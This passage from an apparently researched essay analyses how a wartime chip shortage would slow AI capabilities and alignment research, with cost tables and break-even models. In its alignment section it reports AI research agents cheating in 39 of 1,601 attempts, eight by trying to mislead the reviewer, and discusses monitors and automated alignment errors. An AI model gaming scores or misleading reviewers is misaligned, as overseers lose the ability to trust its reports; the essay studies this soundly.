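For now, compute looks like the tighter limit. Reuters reports that Anthropic is telling investors that access to compute is becoming the key constraint on AI development. Anthropic has a reason to say this, since it is trying to justify $518 billion of spending on compute, but it must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the chips, which suggests it believes the claim.

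### A recession on top of the shortage

A war over Taiwan would probably also cause a recession, and investment in AI could collapse. AI companies and their suppliers were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP, and this spending already took up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Having less money for chips would make little difference while there were few to buy, but a collapse in investment would still slow progress by making it harder for developers to cover their running costs and by delaying the rebuilding of chip production.

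Some developers could pay their running costs for years. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. That would cover its compute bill for about seven years at the early 2026 rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five compute deals with the largest stated amounts will cost roughly $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, and at that rate the money would last little more than a year. In a war, suppliers could not deliver most of that capacity. How much Anthropic would still owe depends on the contracts, at least one of which requires payment only for delivered capacity.

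Developers that rely on investors for their next year's budget could fail quickly, and their research teams would break up. Their chips would remain, though, and a stronger company could rent them cheaply. A recession would also reduce demand for AI services, freeing more chips for research. In the first few years, then, the field might lose more researchers than compute to a financial collapse. Progress would suffer more later, if investors who had lost heavily on AI refused to fund new fabs and data centers, prolonging the shortage.

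### How far behind would AI fall?

The next table uses the two equations to estimate roughly how many months the leading developer would be behind the prewar trend under each of these possibilities. The starting assumptions are the same as in the last table.

| What happens after compute stops growing | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 8 months behind | 29 months behind |
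| AI raises research productivity 9% per index point | 7 months behind | 26 months behind |
| AI raises it 15% per index point | 6 months behind | 18 months behind |
| The developer moves all inference chips to research | 5 months behind | 25 months behind |
| One developer gets 4.5 times its former compute | 4 months ahead | 16 months behind |

These figures come from a simple calculation, and nobody has tested the equations under a real freeze. The first row stays the same even if algorithmic efficiency was rising tenfold a year before the war, a high estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also list. The delays would be longer if good methods turn out to need large training runs. They would be shorter if AI gets much better at research on fixed compute, and above the 15% threshold progress could eventually overtake the old trend.

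The last row unrealistically assumes that a developer could take over its rivals' chips immediately. A developer that managed this could fully make up for a one-year blockade, but not for a three-year shortage, because it can take over its rivals' compute only once, while the prewar trend used for comparison keeps rising.

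## Would alignment research slow down less?

Most alignment work that people do today would probably slow down less than capabilities research, because researchers' time costs far more than the chips they use. But AI agents are starting to do some of this work, and they need chips to run on as well as for experiments.

### How much compute alignment research uses

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post on which research fields AI will speed up first, scores ten fields on whether labor or compute limits them. A high score means labor limits the field more than compute does.

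| Safety field | Score | Capabilities field | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 10.0 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) | 6.6 |
| AI control (getting useful work safely from AI that may be untrustworthy) | 8.1 | Training and inference efficiency | 5.3 |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | 7.9 | Post-training (refining a model after its first, largest training stage) | 4.4 |
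| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 7.6 | Data generation | 3.9 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check) | 6.8 | Pre-training (the first, largest training stage) | 2.1 |

These scores are subjective. They combine one person's judgment, after about a week's work, with ratings from three AI models. Still, the lowest safety score is slightly above the highest capabilities score, and the averages are 8.1 for safety and 4.5 for capabilities.

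Theoretical alignment research needs almost no compute. For example, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reasons about how a plan to automate alignment research could fail, and such reasoning takes no AI chips. Theory may also gain the most from a delay. In much of it, each result builds on the last, so hiring more people can't fully make up for having fewer years.

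*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives unusually detailed costs for the other kinds of research. The paper is mainly about AI agents that do alignment research, but it also reports tests of ideas from human researchers, and many of the methods tested use interpretability tools.

One such tool is activation steering. Researchers find a direction in a model's internal numbers that is associated with a behavior, such as flattering the user, and then push the numbers away from it. About a quarter of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed used steering. Each method had a budget of roughly 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. So basic interpretability tools need little compute on small models. A frontier model takes many more chips just to run, and researchers also need access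 to its internals, which few people outside the company that built it have.

Training experiments on small models are cheap too. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and tested each idea in three training runs. If every run took the full half hour allowed, the total was 45 hours on a single chip. The researchers were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, or up to $1,200. Compute was probably around 1% of the total cost.

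A chip shortage could slow alignment research even though the field uses few chips. A university group that loses four of its eight chips can run only half as many experiments. But keeping this research supplied would take very few chips.

### What AI agents can do, and what they cost

Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model and sent the model to a separate evaluator. After that, it could read the other agents' results and try again.

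The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark it measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or copy the behavior of a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

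Across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work. On deception, the agents averaged 85% over several runs, while methods from six human researchers averaged 20%. For all ten failures, the best methods also raised scores on another benchmark the agents had never seen. In nearly all cases, they improved behavior in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations to draw out bad behavior from another.

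The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks because the human researchers each proposed an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could make around 150 attempts and keep the best. The methods also reduced general ability somewhat. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The evaluator accepted these because its test was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

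In two larger experiments, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in bigger open models, one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 72 billion. Average harm scores in the audit, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 6.2 to 4.9 in the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 in the larger. The rules kept the agents from raising their own scores by making the models refuse more harmless requests.

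| Type of research | Example | Reported or calculated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Bowkis and colleagues | Almost no compute |
| Interpretability tools on small models | Steering methods in Chen and colleagues | About 30 minutes on one H200 per method |
| Training experiments that people design | Human ideas in Chen and colleagues | About 1.5 hours on one H200 and up to $1,200 of researchers' time per idea |
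| AI agents working on small models | Main runs in Chen and colleagues | Up to $960 to run the agents, plus about 30 minutes on one H200 per method |
| AI agents working on larger models | Week-long runs in Chen and colleagues | 96 H100s for a week per model, plus the cost of running and scoring |

The $960 pays for five agents working 48 hours at about $4 an hour each. Running an agent could become 30 times more expensive in a shortage and still cost less per hour than the human researchers. Even the week-long runs used only about 16,000 H100-hours each. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, would provide that in 34 seconds.

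An earlier project cost more per hour. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026) reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by relying on the weaker supervisor, while human researchers recovered 23%. The agents worked about 800 hours in total for $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

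These costs are low partly because the problems were easy to score. Many important alignment questions have no benchmark, so someone has to judge whether an argument or experiment shows that a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. A shortage that left plenty of chips for agents but few people to check their work could make this more likely.

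Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about what its method did. No cheating method was among the winners, but a more determined agent might have hidden its cheating better.

### Do results on small models carry over?

A chip shortage would not slow alignment research much if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they need frontier models, they would compete directly with capabilities teams for the biggest clusters of chips.

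Some evidence suggests that methods carry over to larger models. Chen and colleagues developed their main methods on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, then applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains held up for all ten failures. But these larger models had at most about 33 billion parameters, less than half the size of the larger open model in their week-long runs.

A test on a frontier model is more relevant. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score with about 2,400 training examples, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. So a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least on failures that an audit can measure. But the experiment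 needed the stronger model, which only Anthropic had.

Narrow tests can also be misleading. When agents optimized for a single benchmark on prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or web page that hijack a model), they closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, they closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Researchers who run fewer tests to save compute could easily be misled in this way.

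The effect is less clear as AI systems take on longer tasks. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* expects nearly the opposite, because capabilities researchers have to measure whether a model can do week-long tasks, while many alignment questions could still be studied in minutes or hours. Both could be right, since "alignment" covers many problems, but the failures that take days to show up are probably among the more dangerous.

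Whitfill and Wu offer a useful way to think about experiments that do need large models. They write the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}},$$

where $K_{\text{research}}$ is the company's research compute, $K_{\text{training}}$ is the compute for training its largest model, and $x$ measures how far researchers can scale down an experiment and still trust the result. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, $x$ is 1,000.

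Research compute and the size of the biggest training run normally grow together, so the number of experiments stays about the same. It would also stay about the same if a war stopped both from growing. By this measure, alignment researchers would lose nothing from the missing growth in chips, but neither would researchers who test new training methods.

That changes if companies put a larger share of their chips into training. In 2024, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for other research as for final training runs. A company that moved from that split to an even one would have a bigger model but could run only a ninth as many full-size experiments to study it.

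Some safety methods also need a lot of compute once they are in use. *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a FAR.AI talk, discusses using small, trustworthy models to monitor larger ones. Because the larger models may eventually outsmart their monitors, the talk calls for alignment techniques that scale with compute as the agents do. The speaker is not fully convinced this will happen, because monitoring a task may be easier than doing it. *The Sweet Lesson* also argues that safety methods should scale with compute. If that is right, a company short of chips would have to choose between monitoring its AI agents properly and running more of them.

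### Would researchers benefit from fewer new models?

If new models came out more slowly, researchers would have more time to study existing ones. Now, a benchmark can go out of date quickly because it is too easy for newer models, and Chen and colleagues had to choose a suitable model for each failure. Interpretability researchers would also have longer to understand one system before a newer one replaced it.

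But the dangerous systems may not exist yet. Some failures are too rare in today's systems for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, but could become serious in stronger ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows for this in its model of AI development, in which safety research may become more productive as AI systems improve, and what researchers learn from early systems may lose some of its value for later ones. Both effects make an early pause less useful.

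How useful the pause is therefore depends on when the war starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. His company sells these models, but the agent experiments support his claim for problems with clear benchmarks. Researchers can also study cheating and deception in existing models. A pause in 2027 would probably give them more to work with than one in 2022 would have.

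A chip shortage would not stop new models, so researchers would still get stronger systems to study, only less often. This seems better for alignment than either a complete halt or the current pace, provided researchers get access to the new models and enough chips to run them.

### A break-even model

A simple model can show how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, and its exponents are assumptions.

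Suppose labor stays constant and the pace of capabilities progress is proportional to compute raised to the power $k$. Suppose also that alignment work per month is proportional to alignment's compute raised to the power $a$. (Earlier, $a$ stood for the monthly amount of alignment work, but here it is an exponent.) A higher exponent means a field depends more on compute.

Now let a war reduce compute to a fraction $s$ of what it would have been. Capabilities progress slows to $s^k$ of its former pace, so reaching a given level takes $1/s^k$ times as long. If alignment's share of compute also changes by a factor $r$, its compute changes by $rs$ and its monthly output by $(rs)^a$. The alignment work done before AI reaches that level changes by

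$$\frac{(rs)^a}{s^k} = s^{a-k}\,r^a.$$

Suppose compute is half what it would have been, $k$ is 0.7 and $a$ is 0.4. If alignment keeps its share of compute, alignment work rises by 23%. The break-even value of $r$ is 0.59, so alignment could lose up to 41% of its share before the shortage reduced alignment work. If the exponents are swapped, so that $a$ is 0.7 and $k$ is 0.4, alignment work falls by 19% even if alignment keeps its share.

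| Exponents, with compute halved | Time to reach a given capability | Alignment work if its share stays the same | Alignment work if its share also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$, $k = 0.7$ (pure theory) | 62% longer | +62% | +62% |
| $a = 0.4$, $k = 0.7$ | 62% longer | +23% | −7% |
| $a = 0.5$, $k = 0.5$ | 41% longer | No change | −29% |
| $a = 0.7$, $k = 0.4$ | 32% longer | −19% | −50% |

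A deeper shortage makes the effect larger in either direction. With compute at an eighth of its no-war level, alignment work rises by 87% when $a = 0.4$ and $k = 0.7$, and falls by 46% when the two values are swapped. In a real war, $s$ would fall each year as compute dropped further below the no-war trend, so a single value for the whole period is a crude average.

The share matters a lot when $a$ is high and not at all for pure theory. Whether it would fall depends on who controls the chips, and recent shortages give some evidence on that.

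### Which exponents are realistic?

An exponent in this model is an elasticity, the percentage change in output when an input changes by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues explain one way to estimate it for research. If a team chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, and doubling every input would double its output, each input's elasticity equals its share of the team's spending.

For capabilities research, they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up nearly all the rest, $k$ would be about 0.67. Other published models assume 0.5.

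How much a chip shortage would slow alignment research depends on whether humans or agents do the work. Compute made up about 1% of the cost of the human ideas that Chen and colleagues tested, which would put $a$ close to zero. That is surely too low for the whole field, because the researchers were following the study's rules rather than choosing their own budgets, and work on frontier models costs far more. When agents do the research, almost the entire cost is compute, and $a$ could approach 1. Automating alignment research therefore makes it cheaper but also more exposed to a chip shortage.

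The same applies to capabilities, so the order in which the two fields automate matters. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that AI will speed up most capabilities research before alignment research, mainly because success is easier to measure in capabilities. If war broke out during that period, capabilities research would be heavily automated, while people would still do much of the alignment work. A chip shortage would therefore slow alignment less, but alignment would already have been falling behind.

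*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute, regardless of the total. A freeze in chips would then leave monthly learning unchanged, and even halving safety's share would cut it by only about 15%. This assumption is more favorable to alignment than any fixed positive exponent on compute. It is reasonable for experiments that have to grow with the frontier model, but harder to defend for research done by AI agents, since fewer chips mean fewer agents.

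Better estimates would need experiments inside AI companies, such as the randomized compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill proposed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making these experiments cheaper by using AI labor instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could ask its alignment and capabilities teams the same questions and compare the answers.

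Measuring alignment progress is the harder problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. For narrow failures, the gap-closing score could serve as a measure of progress. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. If cutting the chips by three quarters had the same effect as stopping that early, $a$ would be only about 0.16. This is weak evidence, because scores on any single problem flatten as the easy improvements run out, and the agents that METR set to speed up NanoGPT training leveled off in much the same way.

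## Which outside researchers lost compute in the shortages of 2023–2024 and 2026?

AI chips ran short in 2023–2024 and again in 2026, both times because demand jumped. Startups that rented their chips had the most trouble. Universities mostly own theirs, so they probably kept what they had, though they already had far less compute than industry. Safety groups outside the AI companies include both renters and owners, so a war would not affect them all equally.

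### How the 2023 shortage began and ended

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's H100 chip arrived the following March. Investors put billions of dollars into startups that hoped to train rival models, and nearly all of them wanted H100s. In August 2023, Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* added up what the main buyers might want and reached about 432,000 chips, worth some $15 billion. The total relied on guesses and counted some chips twice, under both a cloud company and its customer. TSMC was short of packaging capacity and expected the problem to last about 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*. AIwire (2023) put the retail price of an H100 at about $30,000 and cited an estimate that Nvidia spent $3,320 to make one.

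The wait for an H100 peaked at 8 to 11 months, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024). Renting was only somewhat quicker. Pascal estimated that a startup ordering 5,000 chips in August 2023 would get some after four or five months and the rest by about the sixth month. Microsoft's and Google's clouds were effectively full for customers who wanted hundreds of H100s, and Amazon's was nearly full. The Information also found that the big cloud companies were limiting what customers could rent and that some customers were waiting months.

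Nvidia raised its prices and also chose which customers to supply. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, described some of the criteria at a conference in September 2023. Nvidia wanted to see a purchase order, a data center that could handle the chips' speed and heat, and a workload that suited them, according to climateerinvest's *Need Some H100 GPUs?* (2023), a repost of an article from the trade site HPCwire.

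Pascal adds that Nvidia would increase a cloud company's allocation for an end customer it was excited about, preferably one with a well-known name or impressive founders. Nvidia also seemed to favor clouds that were not designing rival chips, such as CoreWeave, in which it had invested. Counting future deliveries, CoreWeave had more H100s than Google's cloud. Pascal relied partly on anonymous industry sources and labels some of this as speculation. If this account is right, a small safety nonprofit had little to offer Nvidia.

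The shortage eased sooner than TSMC had expected. By February 2024 the wait for an H100 was down to three or four months, and some large buyers were reselling chips. Part of the demand had come from fear of the shortage. Pascal had noticed companies ordering chips before they needed them, in case they could not get them later.

Cheah, in *$2 H100s*, writes that the remaining demand weakened because Meta and others released open models good enough that many companies adapted these instead of training their own. Adapting an open model usually takes a single server with eight chips, while training even a fairly small model from scratch takes 16 servers or more. Many startups had signed contracts for three to five years to get chips sooner, and they now sublet the ones they no longer needed. Delayed chip orders arrived at about the same time. Cheah runs a company that hosts open models, so this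 explanation suits his business, but Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, also report that the market had cooled by March 2025.

### The 2026 shortage

The 2026 shortage came mainly from people using AI models rather than from startups training them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes it to coding agents and to image and video generation. Memory had also become so expensive that some cloud operators delayed or canceled new servers.

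SemiAnalysis also first reported the widely repeated rise in H100 rents from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. Every month the firm asks more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies about one-year contracts and checks their answers against actual deals. It brokers some of those deals and sells more detailed price data, so it has a financial interest in the market. Still, its figures are probably a better guide than advertised prices, since customers negotiate most large rentals privately. Rents for newer chips rose faster. The spot price of a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, went from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring, according to Tunguz, an investor who follows these prices.

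In the table below, the 2023 and 2024 rents come from Cheah and the later ones from SemiAnalysis. The last column is each rent multiplied by the number of hours in a year.

| Period | Rent for one H100 | Eight H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| First rentals in 2023 | About $4.70 an hour | $329,000 |
| 2023 peak | Over $8 an hour | Over $560,000 |
| Early 2024 | About $2.85 an hour | $200,000 |
| August 2024, short rentals by auction | $1–2 an hour | $70,000–140,000 |
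| October 2025, one-year contracts | $1.70 an hour | $119,000 |
| March 2026, one-year contracts | $2.35 an hour | $165,000 |

These are different kinds of rental, so small differences between rows mean little. But H100s were clearly much cheaper in 2026 than at the 2023 peak, not surprisingly for a three-year-old chip. Finding any to rent was the harder part. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

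Outside researchers have the weakest position in this market. The big AI developers sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips, smaller AI companies usually rent for one to three years, and much of the hourly supply is left over from these longer contracts. In early 2026 the big developers renewed the contracts on their old H100s and also took some of the shorter contracts, which left very little for anyone who needed a few chips for a few weeks.

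Cloud companies also favored their own teams and their largest customers, according to *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* (The Information, April 24, 2026). (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) Wallstreetcn's *算力 “阶级森严”?* (2026), a Chinese news article, retells the report in detail. Microsoft sorted its cloud customers into three tiers and gave priority to the top tier, the roughly 1,000 that spent the most. Customers who wanted Blackwell chips had to rent at least 1,000 for at least a year. Microsoft told its staff that customers should expect long waits until at least the end of 2026.

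The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) also gives the 1,000-chip minimum, but it seems to draw on the same report, so it is not independent confirmation. Microsoft did not immediately comment when MT Newswires asked about the story.

In 2026, Krea, an image-generation startup, agreed to pay $3.70 an hour for each Blackwell chip, up from $2.80 six months earlier. At that price, 1,000 chips cost about $32 million a year. Krea had raised $83 million, yet some cloud sales staff stopped answering its calls and others insisted on a three-year contract. Lightning AI, a smaller cloud company, had about 40,000 GPUs online and requests for 400,000 from around 40 customers. Goldman (2026) reported in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* that even some of Nvidia's own researchers could not get enough chips.

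Contract length could matter more to a safety group than the hourly price. Each of the week-long agent runs by Chen and colleagues used 96 H100s. At $2.35 an hour per chip, a run costs about $38,000, which many nonprofits could afford. If the only contract on offer lasts a year, the same chips cost almost $2 million. The group could sublet them for the other 51 weeks, as some renters did in 2026, but it would risk having to pay most of that sum itself if it found no takers.

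Under another Microsoft rule, pay-as-you-go customers and startups with free credits could lose their GPUs if they left them idle for even a few hours. This would also be awkward for researchers, because a small team often runs an experiment for a day and then spends several days working out what the results mean.

### What academics had before and during the shortages

The best-known figures on academics' lack of compute predate both shortages. They come from *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto et al., 2023), which surveyed 312 NLP researchers in universities and companies in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. And 57.4% of the respondents had been unable to run important experiments in the previous year because they lacked compute.

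Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed academics in April 2024, when the first shortage was already easing. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, most of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and some could use four for weeks. Most relied on chips their university owned, often older or cheaper models than the H100, and 85% had no budget for renting. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's compute at three out of five or lower. One complained of waiting two or three days to use the chips, and another said the lines got much longer before conference deadlines.

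The surveys are hard to compare because they asked different people different questions, and Khandelwal and colleagues found their 50 volunteers through social media and word of mouth. But neither gives any sign that academics lost many chips between the two surveys. Higher rental prices could hardly have hurt the 85% who had no money to rent chips. The shortage probably delayed new purchases, though. Only 10% of the respondents in 2024 could use H100s, and a university that ordered some in mid-2023 might have waited most of a year for them.

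Industry had pulled ahead of academia in compute long before the shortages. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) examined 650 notable AI models. In the early 2010s, academic labs made about 65% of the models that used the most compute for their time, but by the early 2020s they made about 10%. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

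Besiroglu and colleagues also checked the hardware behind 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and found that teams with industry authors used equipment about five times as powerful as other teams. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues, who found no statistically significant difference between academia and industry, and with CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, which reports similar hardware use in both. A few people with very large amounts of hardware probably explain the conflict. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 15 people had access to 86% of all the GPUs that respondents reported. People like these raise the industry average, while an ordinary researcher at a company may have little more than an academic.

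In *Resource Democratization*, more than 500 AI researchers expressed more concern about finding talent and data than about compute. CSET found that the people who already used the most compute worried most about not having enough. If the same is true of alignment researchers, a shortage would mainly hurt outside groups that train or run large models.

There seems to be no comparable survey from the 2026 shortage. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) discusses academics' access to compute, but its figures for individual researchers come from the 2024 survey. It also reports that the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, although its total budget held steady, and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. For a university group that needs a grant to buy chips, the drop in grants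 could matter more than the 2026 rise in chip rents.

### Would outside safety groups lose their compute first?

Nobody seems to have measured how much compute outside safety groups lost in either shortage. The startups' experience suggests that groups that rent by the hour, or whose contracts are about to expire, would be among the first to lose compute. They are small customers who earn no revenue from the chips, and a cloud company gains little by keeping them.

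But much outside alignment research needs few chips, and a group that owns its chips can keep working through a shortage. In the 2024 survey, 70–80% of academics used their GPUs for jobs such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones, and 57% used them to analyze models. Only 17% trained models from scratch, all with under a billion parameters. For steady use, owning was also much cheaper than renting. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years.

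Academics can also get more out of the chips they have. Khandelwal and colleagues tried combinations of standard techniques for speeding up training and saving memory. Training Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on four A100s would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 days with the best combination. On two A100s, the best combination would take 36 days. So a group that had not used these techniques could lose half its chips and still finish sooner than before. Groups that already use them have less room to adapt.

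Open models protect outside researchers too, because nobody can take back a model that a group has downloaded. By 2022 many academics were studying models that companies had trained and released. The number of NeurIPS papers on Google's open language model BERT, for instance, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. In a long shortage, companies might release fewer open models, and outsiders' research might become less relevant as the systems they studied fell further behind the frontier.

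Public computing programs are meant to help researchers who cannot buy or rent enough chips. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot that supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In 2023 Anna Eshoo, a congresswoman who backed a bill to establish it permanently, told TIME that it would serve researchers in universities, nonprofits and government. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run it. ACCESS, an older American program that gives researchers time on shared computers, has reached more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027.

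Most of this public compute goes to universities that are already strong in research. From 2014 to 2023, the top American research universities had about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. A safety nonprofit with no university partner may find these resources hard to use. Access also differs a lot between countries. Swiss universities were due to share 10,000 H100s under a national program, while one professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster.

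The UK set up its own AI Research Resource partly in response to the same gap. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that public schemes give priority to safety, security and interpretability, because companies may do too little of this research. Without such a rule, alignment researchers compete for computing time with every other field that uses AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has lent time on its own cluster directly to outside safety researchers. A charity that owns chips can keep lending them when rents rise, but one that buys cloud credits gets fewer hours for the same money.

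Protecting the whole field's compute would take few chips. If 2,000 safety researchers outside the companies each needed four H100s, they would need 8,000 chips in total, or 0.05% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in the world. At March 2026 rents, those chips would cost about $165 million a year, which is a lot for charities but very little for a government or a large AI company. The researchers could still lose their compute, because someone with chips would have to decide that protecting it was worthwhile.

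### Why a war would be different

Demand caused these shortages, and the factories kept running. In 2023 TSMC could expand its packaging capacity, and customers who waited eventually got their chips, so a research group could plan around a delay of six months or a year. After a war over Taiwan, a group whose compute contract ended might have to wait several years for new supply, and by then nearly every one- or two-year contract would have expired.

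| How a safety group gets compute | What it would probably lose in a war |
|---|---|
| Owns its chips | Nothing at first, then any chips that fail and that it cannot replace |
| Rents them on a contract | All of them when the contract ends, if a richer customer wants them |
| Rents them by the hour | Most of them, quite soon |
| Uses a public cluster | Whatever the government needs for other work |
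| Pays to use a company's AI model | Some access, if the company gives priority to its own work or larger customers |

The table is a rough judgment based on the two shortages. Its last row matters more as AI agents take over alignment experiments, because a group that owns its chips may still depend on a company for the model that runs its agents. These agents are cheap enough that groups could afford a higher price. Losing access altogether would be worse, although open models could do some of the work.

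Chips that owners barely use could provide some relief. Exame cites a report in which Cast AI says that 95% of the GPU capacity in thousands of organizations sits idle. Cast AI sells software for cutting cloud bills, so it has a commercial reason to look for waste, but even a tiny part of that capacity would be enough for every outside safety group. In 2024 companies sublet spare chips because new ones were arriving and rents were falling. In a war they would have more reason to keep their spare chips.

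Chip rents could also fall at first. In a financial crash, a safety group with savings might rent failed startups' chips for less than before. Rents can fall quickly when buyers disappear, as they did in 2024. But charitable funding would probably shrink too, since much of the money for AI safety comes from technology fortunes. To take advantage of a crash, a group would need to have cash already or buy chips before the war.

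Buying chips early only helps for a few years. Many academics in the 2024 survey were using A100s and RTX 3090s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, so the oldest are already near the end of a typical chip's life. Researchers working on small models may not mind slow machines, but they would still have fewer working chips each year. AI companies replacing their own losses could outbid them for any new ones.

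So outside groups that rent compute look likely to lose it early, while those that own chips would lose it slowly. The effect on alignment research as a whole may be modest, because the AI companies have so much more compute. In the AI Futures Project's baseline, a leading company uses 5% of its compute for safety. For a company with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, that would be about 85,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the 8,000 chips in the example above. If that company cut its safety share from 5% to 4%, safety research would lose more compute than all the outside groups in the example have.

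## How do AI companies divide scarce compute between safety and other work?

The AI Futures Project's baseline assumes a 5% safety share, and no leading AI company seems to publish its actual share. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its compute to safety, and from what companies did when chips ran short in 2026. This evidence suggests that a company short of chips will keep the safety work it needs to release its next model and cut back research on problems that may appear only in later models.

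### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The company said it had no solution, gave the team four years to find one and promised it 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Chips were scarce at the time, so the team's history is the closest thing to a test of how safety researchers inside an AI company fare in a shortage.

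The promise left unclear whether the compute was for the new team alone or for every team working on the problem. OpenAI introduced the team and dedicated the compute "to this effort" in one sentence of its announcement, but said in another that it expected many teams to contribute. Readers generally took the compute to be for the team, as Shapira did in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month.

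The amount was unclear too. OpenAI never told the team how to calculate it, according to an unnamed source in Kahn's Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The promise could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

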